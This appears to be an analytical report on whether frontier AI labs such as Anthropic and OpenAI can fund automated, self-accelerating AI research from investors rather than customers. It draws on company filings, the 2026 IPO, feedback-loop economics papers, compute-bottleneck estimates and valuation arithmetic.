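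| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November 2026 | It had missed one in the past and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November 2026 | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last statement is as much a forecast as a measurement. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The filing does not name or date the future models, and outsiders cannot check forecasts that Anthropic has not published. METR's work still makes the claim plausible. Using Anthropic's private figures, METR calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97 by the summer, just short of a doubling, although most of the relevant researchers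 at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

Anthropic also has a financial reason to sound confident. *When AI builds itself* appeared about a week after the company filed confidentially for its stock-market listing, and Nolan reports that some observers wondered whether the paper was meant to create excitement. If it was, that would be evidence that investors will pay for the prospect of automated research.

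According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示* (2026), a Chinese news report on the November filing, Anthropic does not expect to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes possible. The company is considering a policy change to keep people in charge. Human oversight could slow AI-driven research and so lengthen the time that someone has to fund it.

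In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### How long the money has to last

A lab needs funding only until the gains from automated research arrive. Savings and patient investors may be enough if that takes a year, but the lab will probably need customers if it takes ten.

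Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion. The table shows roughly how long that cash would pay for compute, starting from the third quarter's bill of nearly $10 billion, if Anthropic had no revenue, raised no more money and spent nothing on staff.

| Growth in compute spending | How long $131 billion would last |
|---|---|
| None | About 39 months |
| Doubles each year | About 19 months |
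| Quadruples each year | About 14 months |

Anthropic could therefore continue its research for a year or more without customers, which is long enough to matter if the loop is short. The cash would also cover the commitments due before September 2027, but less than a sixth of everything Anthropic has promised to spend. A lab that expected decisive gains only in the 2030s could not plan to go without customers.

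OpenAI has less financial leeway. Without customers, it would need about $145 billion from other sources in 2027, the last full year before its target date. Even a lab close to automating its research may need to keep its existing customers, though it may not need many new ones.

Faster research is not always cheaper. Suppose a lab needs ten more advances to reach its goal. If AI lets it make them twice as quickly on the same chips, it rents those chips for half as long and pays half as much. If it can double its speed only by running twice as many experiments on twice as many chips, it pays the same total sooner. Faster research therefore does the most to weaken the argument that labs need revenue when the speedup comes from better algorithms rather than more chips.

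Early signs of success could also bring in money before the loop is complete. Investors who see research speeding up may keep paying for another year. The danger for the lab is a long period when research costs more but has not yet produced results impressive enough to attract new money.

### Where the two sides disagree

The disagreement comes down to these points:

- **The cost of the next advance.** Better algorithms might replace extra chips, or they might give researchers more ideas to test and so increase the demand for chips.
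- **The patience of investors and suppliers.** They might keep paying for the prospect of much more powerful AI, or stop as soon as sales disappoint.
- **The depth of other pockets.** Profitable parent companies and governments would have to be both able and willing to spend at the scale of a frontier lab.
- **The number of customers a lab needs.** A few large buyers might cover the cost of research, or a lab might need millions of users.
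- **The value of weaker models.** A lab that keeps its best model for itself has to earn enough from the ones it sells, against rivals who may release theirs.
- **The need for users' data.** If research depends on information from everyday use, no amount of outside money can fully replace adoption.
- **The length of the loop.** The sooner automated research produces large gains, the less any of the other limits on funding will matter.

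## How much the next advance depends on more money

If better algorithms can replace extra chips, a lab could keep advancing on the computing power it already has. Otherwise, it needs more money from customers or investors for each advance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) covers both possibilities with a single formula. Seven of the nine authors work at universities, and the lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR.

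In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI improves at an ever faster rate even if outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, do not grow. A lab that has not reached this point can still make progress, but the progress slows unless someone keeps adding researchers, chips or data.

### How the loops work

The model begins with algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that halves the compute doubles the efficiency. Better algorithms cut the compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, about 700-fold in seven years.

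Algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data determine capability. In the core feedback loop, more capable models help researchers find better algorithms, which raise capability further. This research also uses compute, both for experiments and for running the AI systems that do the work. In the economic feedback loop, capability raises output, which can be a country's GDP or one firm's revenue, and that output pays for more compute and data.

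The strength of each link is its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The strength of a whole loop is the product of its elasticities, because each link acts only on the change produced by the link before it. Suppose that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.4%, and that a 1% gain in capability raises the pace of algorithmic progress by 0.75%. The 1% gain in efficiency then raises the pace of progress by 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.3%. If any elasticity is zero, the loop is broken, however strong the other links are.

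Past discoveries also affect the search for new ones directly, by giving researchers better tools and by using up the easiest ideas. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has taken ever more research effort. The elasticity of this link is below 1, so when efficiency is 1% higher, new improvements are less than 1% larger, and the percentage growth rate falls unless the other loops make up the shortfall.

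### The formula with money in it

The full condition contains eight elasticities. The values in this table are invented.

| Letter | What a 1% rise in one quantity does to another | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Algorithmic efficiency → pace of algorithmic progress, directly | 0.5 |
| c | Capability → pace of algorithmic progress | 0.75 |
| p | Algorithmic efficiency → capability | 0.4 |
| m | Capability → money | 0.5 |
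| t | Training compute → capability | 0.4 |
| d | Data → capability | 0.1 |
| e | Compute for experiments → pace of algorithmic progress | 0.3 |
| k | Compute for running AI researchers → pace of algorithmic progress | 0.2 |

Progress accelerates by itself if:

cp / (1 − a) + m(t + d) + mp(e + k) / (1 − a) > 1

The first term, the core loop, equals 0.6. With a at 0.5, the direct effect of past discoveries falls 0.5 short of what acceleration requires. The core loop adds 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, which is 60% of that shortfall.

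The second term covers money spent on training compute and data. A 1% gain in capability brings in 0.5% more money, which buys 0.5% more of both and raises capability by another 0.25%. This loop needs no new algorithms, since a lab could keep it going by training ever larger models with the same methods.

The third term covers extra money spent on research compute, which pays for more experiments and more AI researchers. The researchers find better algorithms, which raise capability. Multiplying along the loop gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, and dividing by the shortfall of 0.5 gives 0.2.

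The three terms add up to 1.05, just enough for progress to accelerate by itself. If capability brings in no money, m is zero, so the second and third terms vanish and only the core loop is left. The next table shows how the total changes with the flow of money and the strength of the core loop.

| Case | Core loop | Training compute and data | Research compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money follows capability | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
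| Money responds half as strongly | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.825 |
| No money follows | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Stronger core loop, no money follows | 1.10 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Stronger core loop, money follows | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.55 |

In the first three cases, the acceleration sustains itself only if each 1% gain in capability brings in at least about 0.44% more money. Once the core loop reaches 1.1, progress accelerates even without extra money, though more chips would still make it faster.

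A strong core loop removes the need for a growing budget, but it assumes a fixed stock of compute, so a lab that rents its chips still has to keep paying for them.

### Whose money counts

The formula works the same way whether the money comes from customers or investors. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that output can also stand for a lab's whole budget. In that case, m measures how much extra money a gain in capability brings in through sales or fundraising. They note that investors have paid for most of the labs' spending, based on their expectations. A lab could therefore complete the economic loop without any new customers if it impressed investors with an unreleased model.

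The formula therefore favors neither the revenue argument nor the outside-capital argument. It shows how much budgets must grow as capability improves, and the two sides can still disagree about whether investors would increase funding that much without sales.

For money that arrives regardless of capability, such as a fixed annual sum from a parent company, m is zero. The money pays for research but does not grow when the research succeeds. A steadily rising grant could keep progress going, but the acceleration would then depend on the parent's decisions and would not sustain itself.

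### Research skill without commercial value

AI might also become much better at AI research without becoming much more useful to customers. Cunningham and colleagues call the skills that improve algorithms narrow capability and the skills that raise economic output broad capability. Only narrow capability appears in the core loop. If narrow capability improves quickly and broad capability lags, algorithmic progress can accelerate while the rest of the economy barely changes.

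Such a split could happen because AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer. A program can measure whether a new algorithm runs faster, but much commercial work has no such test, and data for it may be scarce. The authors think narrow capability is more likely than broad capability to accelerate in the near term.

The split could let a lab with a strong core loop improve its research systems far beyond anything its customers use. But if a lab's core loop were weak, it would lose the sales that were supposed to make up for that weakness, and would have to persuade investors to fund progress that customers couldn't see.

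So far the two kinds of capability have overlapped, most clearly in coding. The paper describes its clean division between them as a strong simplification and predicts that a narrow acceleration will reach much of software and mathematics.

AI may also improve only some of the algorithms that research depends on. Amdahl's law would then limit the overall gain, because the other algorithms would use as much compute as before. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Either limit could turn an acceleration into a "growth spurt", after which the lab would need more chips again.

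### How strong the core loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the core loop by multiplying three numbers:

1. **The return on research effort.** Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1% increase in effort has gone with about a 1% increase in efficiency. The return is about 1.
2. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** The authors measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Their estimate is 6.5, taken from the relationship between training compute and scores on the index.
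3. **The effect of capability on research effort.** This is the least certain number, so they work out how large it would have to be.

For the product to exceed 1, the third number must be more than about 0.15, which means each extra unit on the index must make research more than about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one unit higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15%.

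One estimate puts the actual productivity gain at about 9% per unit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 units higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which is about 9% per unit, compounded over 16 units. At 15% per unit, productivity would have risen about ninefold.

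The 9% figure may be too high because the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, according to the paper. But it is an average over a period in which AI's contribution was growing, so the figure for the latest models may be well above 9%. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

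The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the published figures collected in the paper differ widely. The table shows the threshold recalculated for four of these figures, assuming that research inputs still triple each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Research gain needed per unit |
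|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Initial training at frontier scale | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training (used by the authors) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 7% |

With the highest figure, the same 9% would already be enough. But research inputs have probably grown faster than threefold since labs began using many coding agents, which would raise the threshold again. So the calibration is better evidence that the core loop is near the threshold than that it is below it.

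### What the estimate leaves out

The 15% threshold applies to the core loop alone. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the economic loops for simplicity and because they expect the larger ones to be slower. Including the economic loops would require five more elasticities, most of which nobody has measured well. It would also lower the threshold, because money would also contribute to further advances.

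Dividing the 9% estimate by the 15% threshold gives about 0.6 for the core loop, the same as in the invented example. Money would then have to contribute at least 0.4 to sustain an acceleration.

A crude calculation suggests that the loop through revenue and training compute could be about as strong as the core loop. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run-rate revenue rose about sixteenfold between the start of 2025 and August 2026, roughly the period in which Claude gained its 16 units of capability. If better capability had caused all of that growth, each unit would have raised revenue by nearly a fifth. Combined with the paper's estimate of how compute affects capability, that gives the loop a strength of about 1.1 through training compute alone. This is surely too high, because revenue also grew as more people adopted existing models, and the limited supply of chips keeps labs from turning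 all their extra money into compute. But even half that strength would roughly match the core loop.

Labs may therefore resemble the first row of the example, where research accelerates only while greater capability brings in more money. That money could still come from investors rather than customers.

A newer estimate puts the core loop closer to sustaining itself. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) holds compute and the number of human researchers fixed and asks whether two kinds of progress are fast enough to sustain the loop. AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or people become the bottleneck. It also has to do those tasks with less and less compute, or the lab spreads the same chips over more work and gains few extra AI researchers.

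For each kind of progress, Tadepalli calculates a return that must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate by itself. The return is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerated by itself in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli cautions that the inputs are too uncertain to treat that share as the probability that it will happen. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a firmer result.

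This estimate also depends on how one counts research inputs. Tadepalli uses the growth in lab staff, about 2.4-fold a year. If inputs tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return on efficiency would fall to about 0.84. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments, so it doesn't show whether a lab would need to buy more chips.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

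A lab with millions of AI researchers might design its experiments so carefully that it needs to run fewer, or the researchers might have to wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) investigated this question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by examining how labs had responded to past prices.

The data are 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers are substitutes (an elasticity of substitution above 1), labs should have switched heavily towards compute. If they are complements (an elasticity below 1), like lorries and drivers, a lab needs both and has little room to switch.

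Whitfill and Wu estimated it in two ways. The first compares researchers with raw research compute. The second compares them with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its best models, since a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The two gave opposite answers:

| Data used | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
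| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method of pricing compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimate of the elasticity is −0.10. Values below zero are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The results differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper while frontier models became much larger. The price of a frontier-scale experiment therefore rose even faster than wages.

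Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds constant the number of frontier-scale experiments each lab could run, which is what the second method is supposed to study. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate falls slightly below 1 when they price compute differently.

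How much more money a lab needs for its next advance depends heavily on whether researchers can substitute for compute. If they can, automated research can speed up on the chips the lab already has. If the two are complements, automated research stalls unless each discovery makes the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. A lab might escape this limit if AI became better than people at predicting large models' behaviour from small ones, because one frontier-scale experiment uses as much compute as 1,000 experiments at a thousandth of the size.

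Past algorithmic progress may also have depended on growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Hans Gundlach and others showing that new algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. A lab with 10 units of compute would then double its capability from 50 to 100 by raising efficiency from 5 to 10, but raising efficiency further, even to 1,000, would add nothing until the lab bought more chips.

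But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size, as university laboratories already do. The historical pattern comes from a period when labs' budgets were rising, so it may understate what they could find on a fixed budget.

Spending on AI agents that do research can also bring diminishing returns. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' work cost about $2,500 per 1% gain, and its returns fell much more slowly. The result comes from a single agent run on one task, but it suggests a lab can't buy unlimited discoveries by running the same model for longer.

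### How long each loop takes

The formula adds the loops together without accounting for how long each one takes. A lab can test a new algorithm long before it can finance and build a data centre. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper published by the research group Forethought, uses the term "generation time" for the time it takes to go round a loop once.

Generation times range from seconds for redesigning the software around a model to months for improving how labs train models, and could reach decades for developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower ones advance too.

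Suppose AI takes two years to double the speed of computers, and the faster computers let it achieve the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. The total time never exceeds four years, so speed would become infinite by the end of the fourth. But if no doubling can take less than six months, speed keeps doubling every six months and its growth rate stops rising. Ord thinks a minimum like this is very likely, so he treats an elasticity above 1 as only limited evidence of an explosion.

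A lab might move far ahead of its customers long before it met the strict condition for self-sustaining acceleration. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, the lab would make as much progress each year as it previously made in a decade.

Economic feedback loops are usually among the slower ones. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that feedback loops beyond algorithms may take five to 20 years, compared with a few months for the algorithmic one. A single lab's economic loop can be quicker because the lab can rent existing data centres without waiting for the whole economy to grow.

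In the invented example, a total of 1.05 would therefore be misleading over a short period. If the core loop takes three months and the economic loops take two years, the lab has only the core loop's 0.6 until the new money and chips arrive, so research would slow in the meantime. Investors can shorten the wait by paying for chips before the sales come in, so outside capital can matter even to a lab that eventually earns enough to cover the cost.

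Over longer periods, the loops can reinforce one another. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one area of research helps the others and higher output pays for more research. Together, the two loops can overcome diminishing returns even if neither could alone. In one simulation, AI fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years.

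Anthropic could pay its current compute bill from savings alone for a little over three years. A lab on a six-year path would need new money well before the end, from customers or from investors who still believed it would succeed.

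## What investors are betting on

Investors paid for most of Anthropic's early research, and sales still cover less than half of OpenAI's spending. If investors provide this money because they expect AI to attract paying customers later, they will provide less when they stop expecting that. If they would pay for more capable AI whether or not anyone adopts it, labs can keep scaling without customers. Share prices give some evidence about which of these is closer to the truth.

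### What a share price stands for

A share gives its owner a claim on part of a company's future profits. Investors pay less for a distant profit than for an immediate one, because they have to wait for it and it may never arrive. Someone who requires a return of 10% a year would pay $100 today for an expected $110 next year or an expected $259 in ten years. A company is worth the sum of the profits investors expect from it, each marked down for the wait.

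Suppose investors value a lab at $1.4 trillion, about the valuation Anthropic was seeking just before it set its final price. Suppose also that the lab pays no dividends and issues no new shares for ten years.

1. To give investors 10% a year, the lab must be worth $1.4 trillion × 1.1^10, or about $3.6 trillion, at the end of the ten years.
2. If investors will then pay 25 times a year's earnings for it, it must earn about $145 billion a year.
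3. If it keeps 30 cents of every dollar of sales as profit, it must sell about $480 billion a year.

Those sales are about six times Anthropic's run rate in October 2026. Reaching them would take growth of roughly 20% a year for a decade, which is far slower than Anthropic has grown recently but would have to last much longer. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Yearly profit needed | Yearly sales needed |
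|---|---|---|
| None | $145 billion | $480 billion |
| Investors require 15% a year | $227 billion | $755 billion |
| Investors later pay only 15 times earnings | $242 billion | $807 billion |
| The lab issues 3% more shares each year | $195 billion | $651 billion |
| The lab keeps 10 cents per dollar of sales | $145 billion | $1.45 trillion |

A frontier lab will probably have to keep issuing shares, and each new share leaves the old ones with a smaller part of the profit.

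In every row, the profit comes from somebody paying for AI. On this reading, investors are funding labs now because they expect sales later, though they may wait a decade or more for a return. Those sales could come from millions of users or from a few very large buyers.

Shareholders can also make money sooner by selling to someone more optimistic. Anthropic's seven co-founders sold nearly $2 billion of their shares when the company listed. Funding can therefore run far ahead of adoption as long as new buyers keep arriving, but each buyer has to believe that profits or another buyer will eventually appear.

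### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. When the sale closed the next day, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had sold 1.1 billion new shares at $83 each, for about $91.6 billion. Seven technology companies, including several of its suppliers, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Together, the two sales raised about $117.6 billion before fees.

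At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.49 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). That is about 18 times its run-rate revenue of $81 billion. Its actual revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*) and about $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Investors therefore paid about 42 times the past year's actual revenue of roughly $35 billion.

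Investors ordered close to seven times the number of shares on offer, and Anthropic set its price above the $70 to $78 range it had advertised. The first trades were at $111.50, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the price had fallen to just over $97 by the close. In the same example, a price of $97 requires about $600 billion of yearly sales in ten years.

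But investors were paying less for each dollar of revenue than they had in the spring. Rolfes calculates that the private valuation of $965 billion was 20.5 times Anthropic's run rate of $47 billion at the time. From then until the listing, the run rate rose by 72% and the valuation by 54%.

### How investors took the slower quarter

Over the summer, investors expected Anthropic to list at about $2 trillion. After growth slowed in the third quarter, chief financial officer Krishna Rao and other executives met major investors in October to "assuage concerns", according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that by the end of the month some investors were discussing valuations of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion.

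Traders on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, marked Anthropic down by only about 4% on the revenue news. Mowshowitz thinks they already knew that Anthropic's models had been weaker than its rivals' for a while.

The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, had also fallen 13% from its early October peak by the time Anthropic set its price. Investors were worried about public opposition to data centres and about interest rates that might make debt too expensive for the firms building them. A 13% fall would have brought $2 trillion down to $1.74 trillion. The remaining drop, to $1.49 trillion, is about another 14%. Some of that probably reflects Anthropic's own slowdown, though shares in young companies often fall further than the index.

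Anthropic made up for the lower valuation by selling more shares, so it still raised $117.6 billion. Raising that amount at a $2 trillion valuation would have given new investors 5.9% of the company. At $1.49 trillion, they received 7.9%. The disappointing quarter therefore left existing owners with about two percentage points less of the company but did not reduce the research budget.

### Why OpenAI is waiting

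OpenAI had intended to list first. It filed confidentially on 8 June 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted shares to trade as early as September at a valuation of $1 trillion. In late June, according to Rolfes, advisers reportedly gave management a choice between listing in 2026 at a lower valuation and waiting until 2027 to seek the full $1 trillion. Altman reportedly refused to lower the target. OpenAI has since indicated that it will probably list in 2027, according to the Milwaukee Sun.

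The stated reason was market volatility. Within days of SpaceX's listing in June, its shares had fallen about a third from their peak. When OpenAI announced its filing, it had also written that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had preferred 2027 since the previous autumn because of the company's large spending commitments and the burden of reporting to public shareholders.

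Rolfes suspects less flattering reasons. A prospectus published in the autumn would have let investors compare OpenAI's 2025 operating loss, reportedly about $21 billion, with Anthropic's first operating profit. OpenAI would also have had to specify spending plans that had changed a great deal within months. Rolfes concludes that OpenAI's managers did not think they could get $1 trillion at the time. This is an analyst's inference, and a company with plenty of cash may simply prefer to sell shares in a calmer market.

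OpenAI hoped that by the time it listed, its business revenue would have caught up with its consumer revenue, and advertising and shopping in ChatGPT would have grown from trials into real lines of business. These are measures of adoption, and OpenAI would have had little reason to wait for advertising figures if it had thought investors were paying mainly for superintelligence.

OpenAI has since offered private investors shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, well above the June target, but has struggled to raise $20 billion from them. Altman said in November that demand for AI shares far outstrips supply. That was true of Anthropic's shares, but OpenAI's slow funding round suggests that investors distinguish between a lab whose sales roughly cover its costs and one that loses more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in.

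### How long the cash would last

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of it was an accounting charge that required no cash payment. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company recorded that increase as a loss. A cash loss of $104 billion would have used up about three-quarters of the money it had ever raised.

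Parekh puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $131.7 billion at the end of June, and Mowshowitz gives almost the same figure. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $122 billion, perhaps because it uses a narrower definition. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since it was founded, so by Parekh's figure it had spent less than $10 billion of outside money, after counting its revenue from customers. Investors' money has mostly served as a reserve that lets Anthropic sign larger contracts than its sales would justify.

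The November share sale raised the total to about $249 billion, leaving aside fees and whatever Anthropic has earned or spent since June. Research compute cost $9.7 billion in the first half of the year, an annual rate of $19.4 billion. The table shows how long the cash would last if Anthropic lost all its customers, raised no more money and spent money only on research compute.

| Yearly spending on research compute | June's cash ($131 billion) | After the share sale ($249 billion) |
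|---|---|---|
| Stays at $19.4 billion | 6.8 years | 12.8 years |
| Doubles each year | 2.9 years | 3.7 years |
| Triples each year | 2.3 years | 3.0 years |

The largest share sale in history pays for six more years of research if spending stays flat, but only about eight months if spending triples each year. Outside capital can therefore support a lab at its present size for a long time, but it can't support exponential growth for long.

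The starting figure is also out of date. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone. If four-fifths of that went to research, research now costs about $32 billion a year. If that cost tripled every year, $249 billion would last about two years and five months.

Anthropic could not keep its spending flat, because it has already committed much of the money. Tully counts seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, of which 70%, or about $441 billion, cannot be cancelled. The cash left after the share sale would cover a little over half of that $441 billion. The $70 billion that Anthropic owes before September 2027 would use more than a quarter of the cash.

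### Labs with nothing to sell

If investors will pay for research without adoption, they should be willing to fund labs that have no customers. Some of them are.

Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion when Rolfes compared the leading AI companies in July 2026. That figure is the price of the whole company, not the money it has to spend. If it sold a tenth of itself at that price, it would raise $3.2 billion, enough to pay for about two months of Anthropic's research compute at the rate of early 2026.

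Recursive Superintelligence is a newer and smaller lab that wants AI to run experiments on itself and rewrite its own code. Investors put in $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV, Alphabet's venture-capital arm and one of the two lead investors, argues in *Recursive Superintelligence* that AI can close the loop of self-improvement because "AI is code, and now AI can code". The company's first goal is a system with the ability of "50,000 PhDs", which it would use on AI research before turning to drugs, batteries and fusion.

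This investment fits the outside-capital argument well. The lab will improve its technology first and look for income later, and that income might come from scientific discoveries without the public ever using its AI. But the investors still need to make a profit eventually. If they give the company a one-in-ten chance of success and want an expected return of 10% a year, a successful outcome would have to make it worth about $120 billion in ten years.

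The $650 million is also tiny by frontier standards. Anthropic spent that much on research compute every 12 days in the first half of 2026. OpenAI spent at about the same rate on all its research in 2025, about $19 billion for the year by Rolfes's account. At $12–15 billion a year per gigawatt, $650 million would rent about 50 megawatts for a year, less than 3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A lab with this much money could discover better algorithms, since useful experiments can be cheap, but it would have to raise far more to train a model at the leaders' scale.

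Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, is a better example of investors paying for frontier research ahead of sales. Rolfes puts its run-rate revenue at $3.2 billion and its valuation at $250 billion, or 78 times revenue, nearly four times Anthropic's multiple at the time. Its revenue was about 7 cents for each dollar of equity raised, which implies that investors had put in roughly $45 billion, enough to build a frontier lab with little money from customers.

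Later events are less encouraging for the outside-capital argument. SpaceX's deal to rent data centres to Anthropic is worth up to $15 billion a year, several times what xAI was earning from its own customers. SpaceX found that its chips were worth more to a lab with stronger demand from customers. Investors can pay to build a frontier data centre, but its owner may still prefer to rent it out rather than use it for research that doesn't yet bring in revenue.

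### Are they paying for superintelligence?

Some investors may be buying a small chance of an enormous payoff from AI far more capable than people, so ordinary sales don't have to account for a lab's whole valuation.

Even a small chance of building superintelligence could account for much of a lab's price. Suppose the lab in the valuation example still has to be worth $3.6 trillion in ten years, but only on average, and investors see a 5% chance that it builds superintelligence and becomes worth $40 trillion. That chance contributes $2 trillion to the average, more than half of the total. In the other 95% of cases, the lab needs to be worth only about $1.7 trillion, which requires $69 billion of yearly profit and about $230 billion of sales, less than half the amount in the original example.

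Changes in the price are better evidence of what investors are betting on than the price alone. If they cared mostly about superintelligence, news about automated research should move valuations more than news about sales. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Eight days later it sold shares at a lower multiple of revenue than in May, near the bottom of the range that investors had been discussing in October.

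That is some evidence against the superintelligence reading, but it is far from conclusive. Share prices were falling everywhere, and Anthropic disclosed its strong October sales around the same time. Investors may also have already expected the research news. And multiples usually fall as growth slows, so a small fall could hide a larger premium for research.

Investors disagree. CBS News quotes a commentator who attributes the swings on Anthropic's first day of trading to "wildly different opinions" about its future profits. A company can raise money both from investors who are optimistic about superintelligence and from those who just expect businesses to buy more software, but if either group lost confidence, the other might not be able to buy all the shares.

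In *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, Garfinkle (2026) reads the prospectus as a reminder that AI still has to be sold. Anthropic spent more than $3 billion on marketing in the first half of 2026, nearly a third of what it spent on research compute. It would not need to spend so much on finding customers if it expected investors to pay for its research indefinitely.

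### Would AGI pay its investors?

The labs are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, but investors might not profit from it. OpenAI warned investors in its earlier for-profit arm that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

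Anthropic's warning is milder. Dina reports that Anthropic asks buyers in its prospectus to try "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms" and says it will balance profit against the public good. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must by law weigh its stated purpose alongside its shareholders' financial interests.

A separate argument holds that competition would erase the profits even if money kept its value. As self-improving AI systems search for the best way to build AI, labs with similar chips and data would eventually find methods that work about equally well, and their products would become interchangeable. Each lab could then win customers only by charging less, until the price barely covered the cost of running the model. Water companies supply something everyone needs, but that alone does not make them profitable. The gains from AGI would go to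 customers and to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as land, minerals or electricity.

Prices are still far from that point. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, excluding research. But Mowshowitz connects the company's third-quarter slowdown with models that compared poorly with OpenAI's, so a few months of weaker products were apparently enough to hold back sales. Parekh expects OpenAI to use Anthropic's published margins as a guide to how far it can undercut Anthropic's prices.

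People who defend the investments have several replies:

- **A short lead could be enough.** The labs may take years to converge. A lab that had AGI to itself for even a few months could earn a great deal, or use the time to build businesses of its own.
- **Labs can keep the best uses for themselves.** They could design drugs or trade shares with their own systems before selling those systems to anybody else.
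- **Customers may not switch.** Data from users, contracts and habit could preserve a profit margin even when the models are equally good.
- **Some investors want more than money.** The very rich gain little from becoming richer. They may gladly pay for longer lives and a more prosperous world, even if most of the benefit goes to other people.

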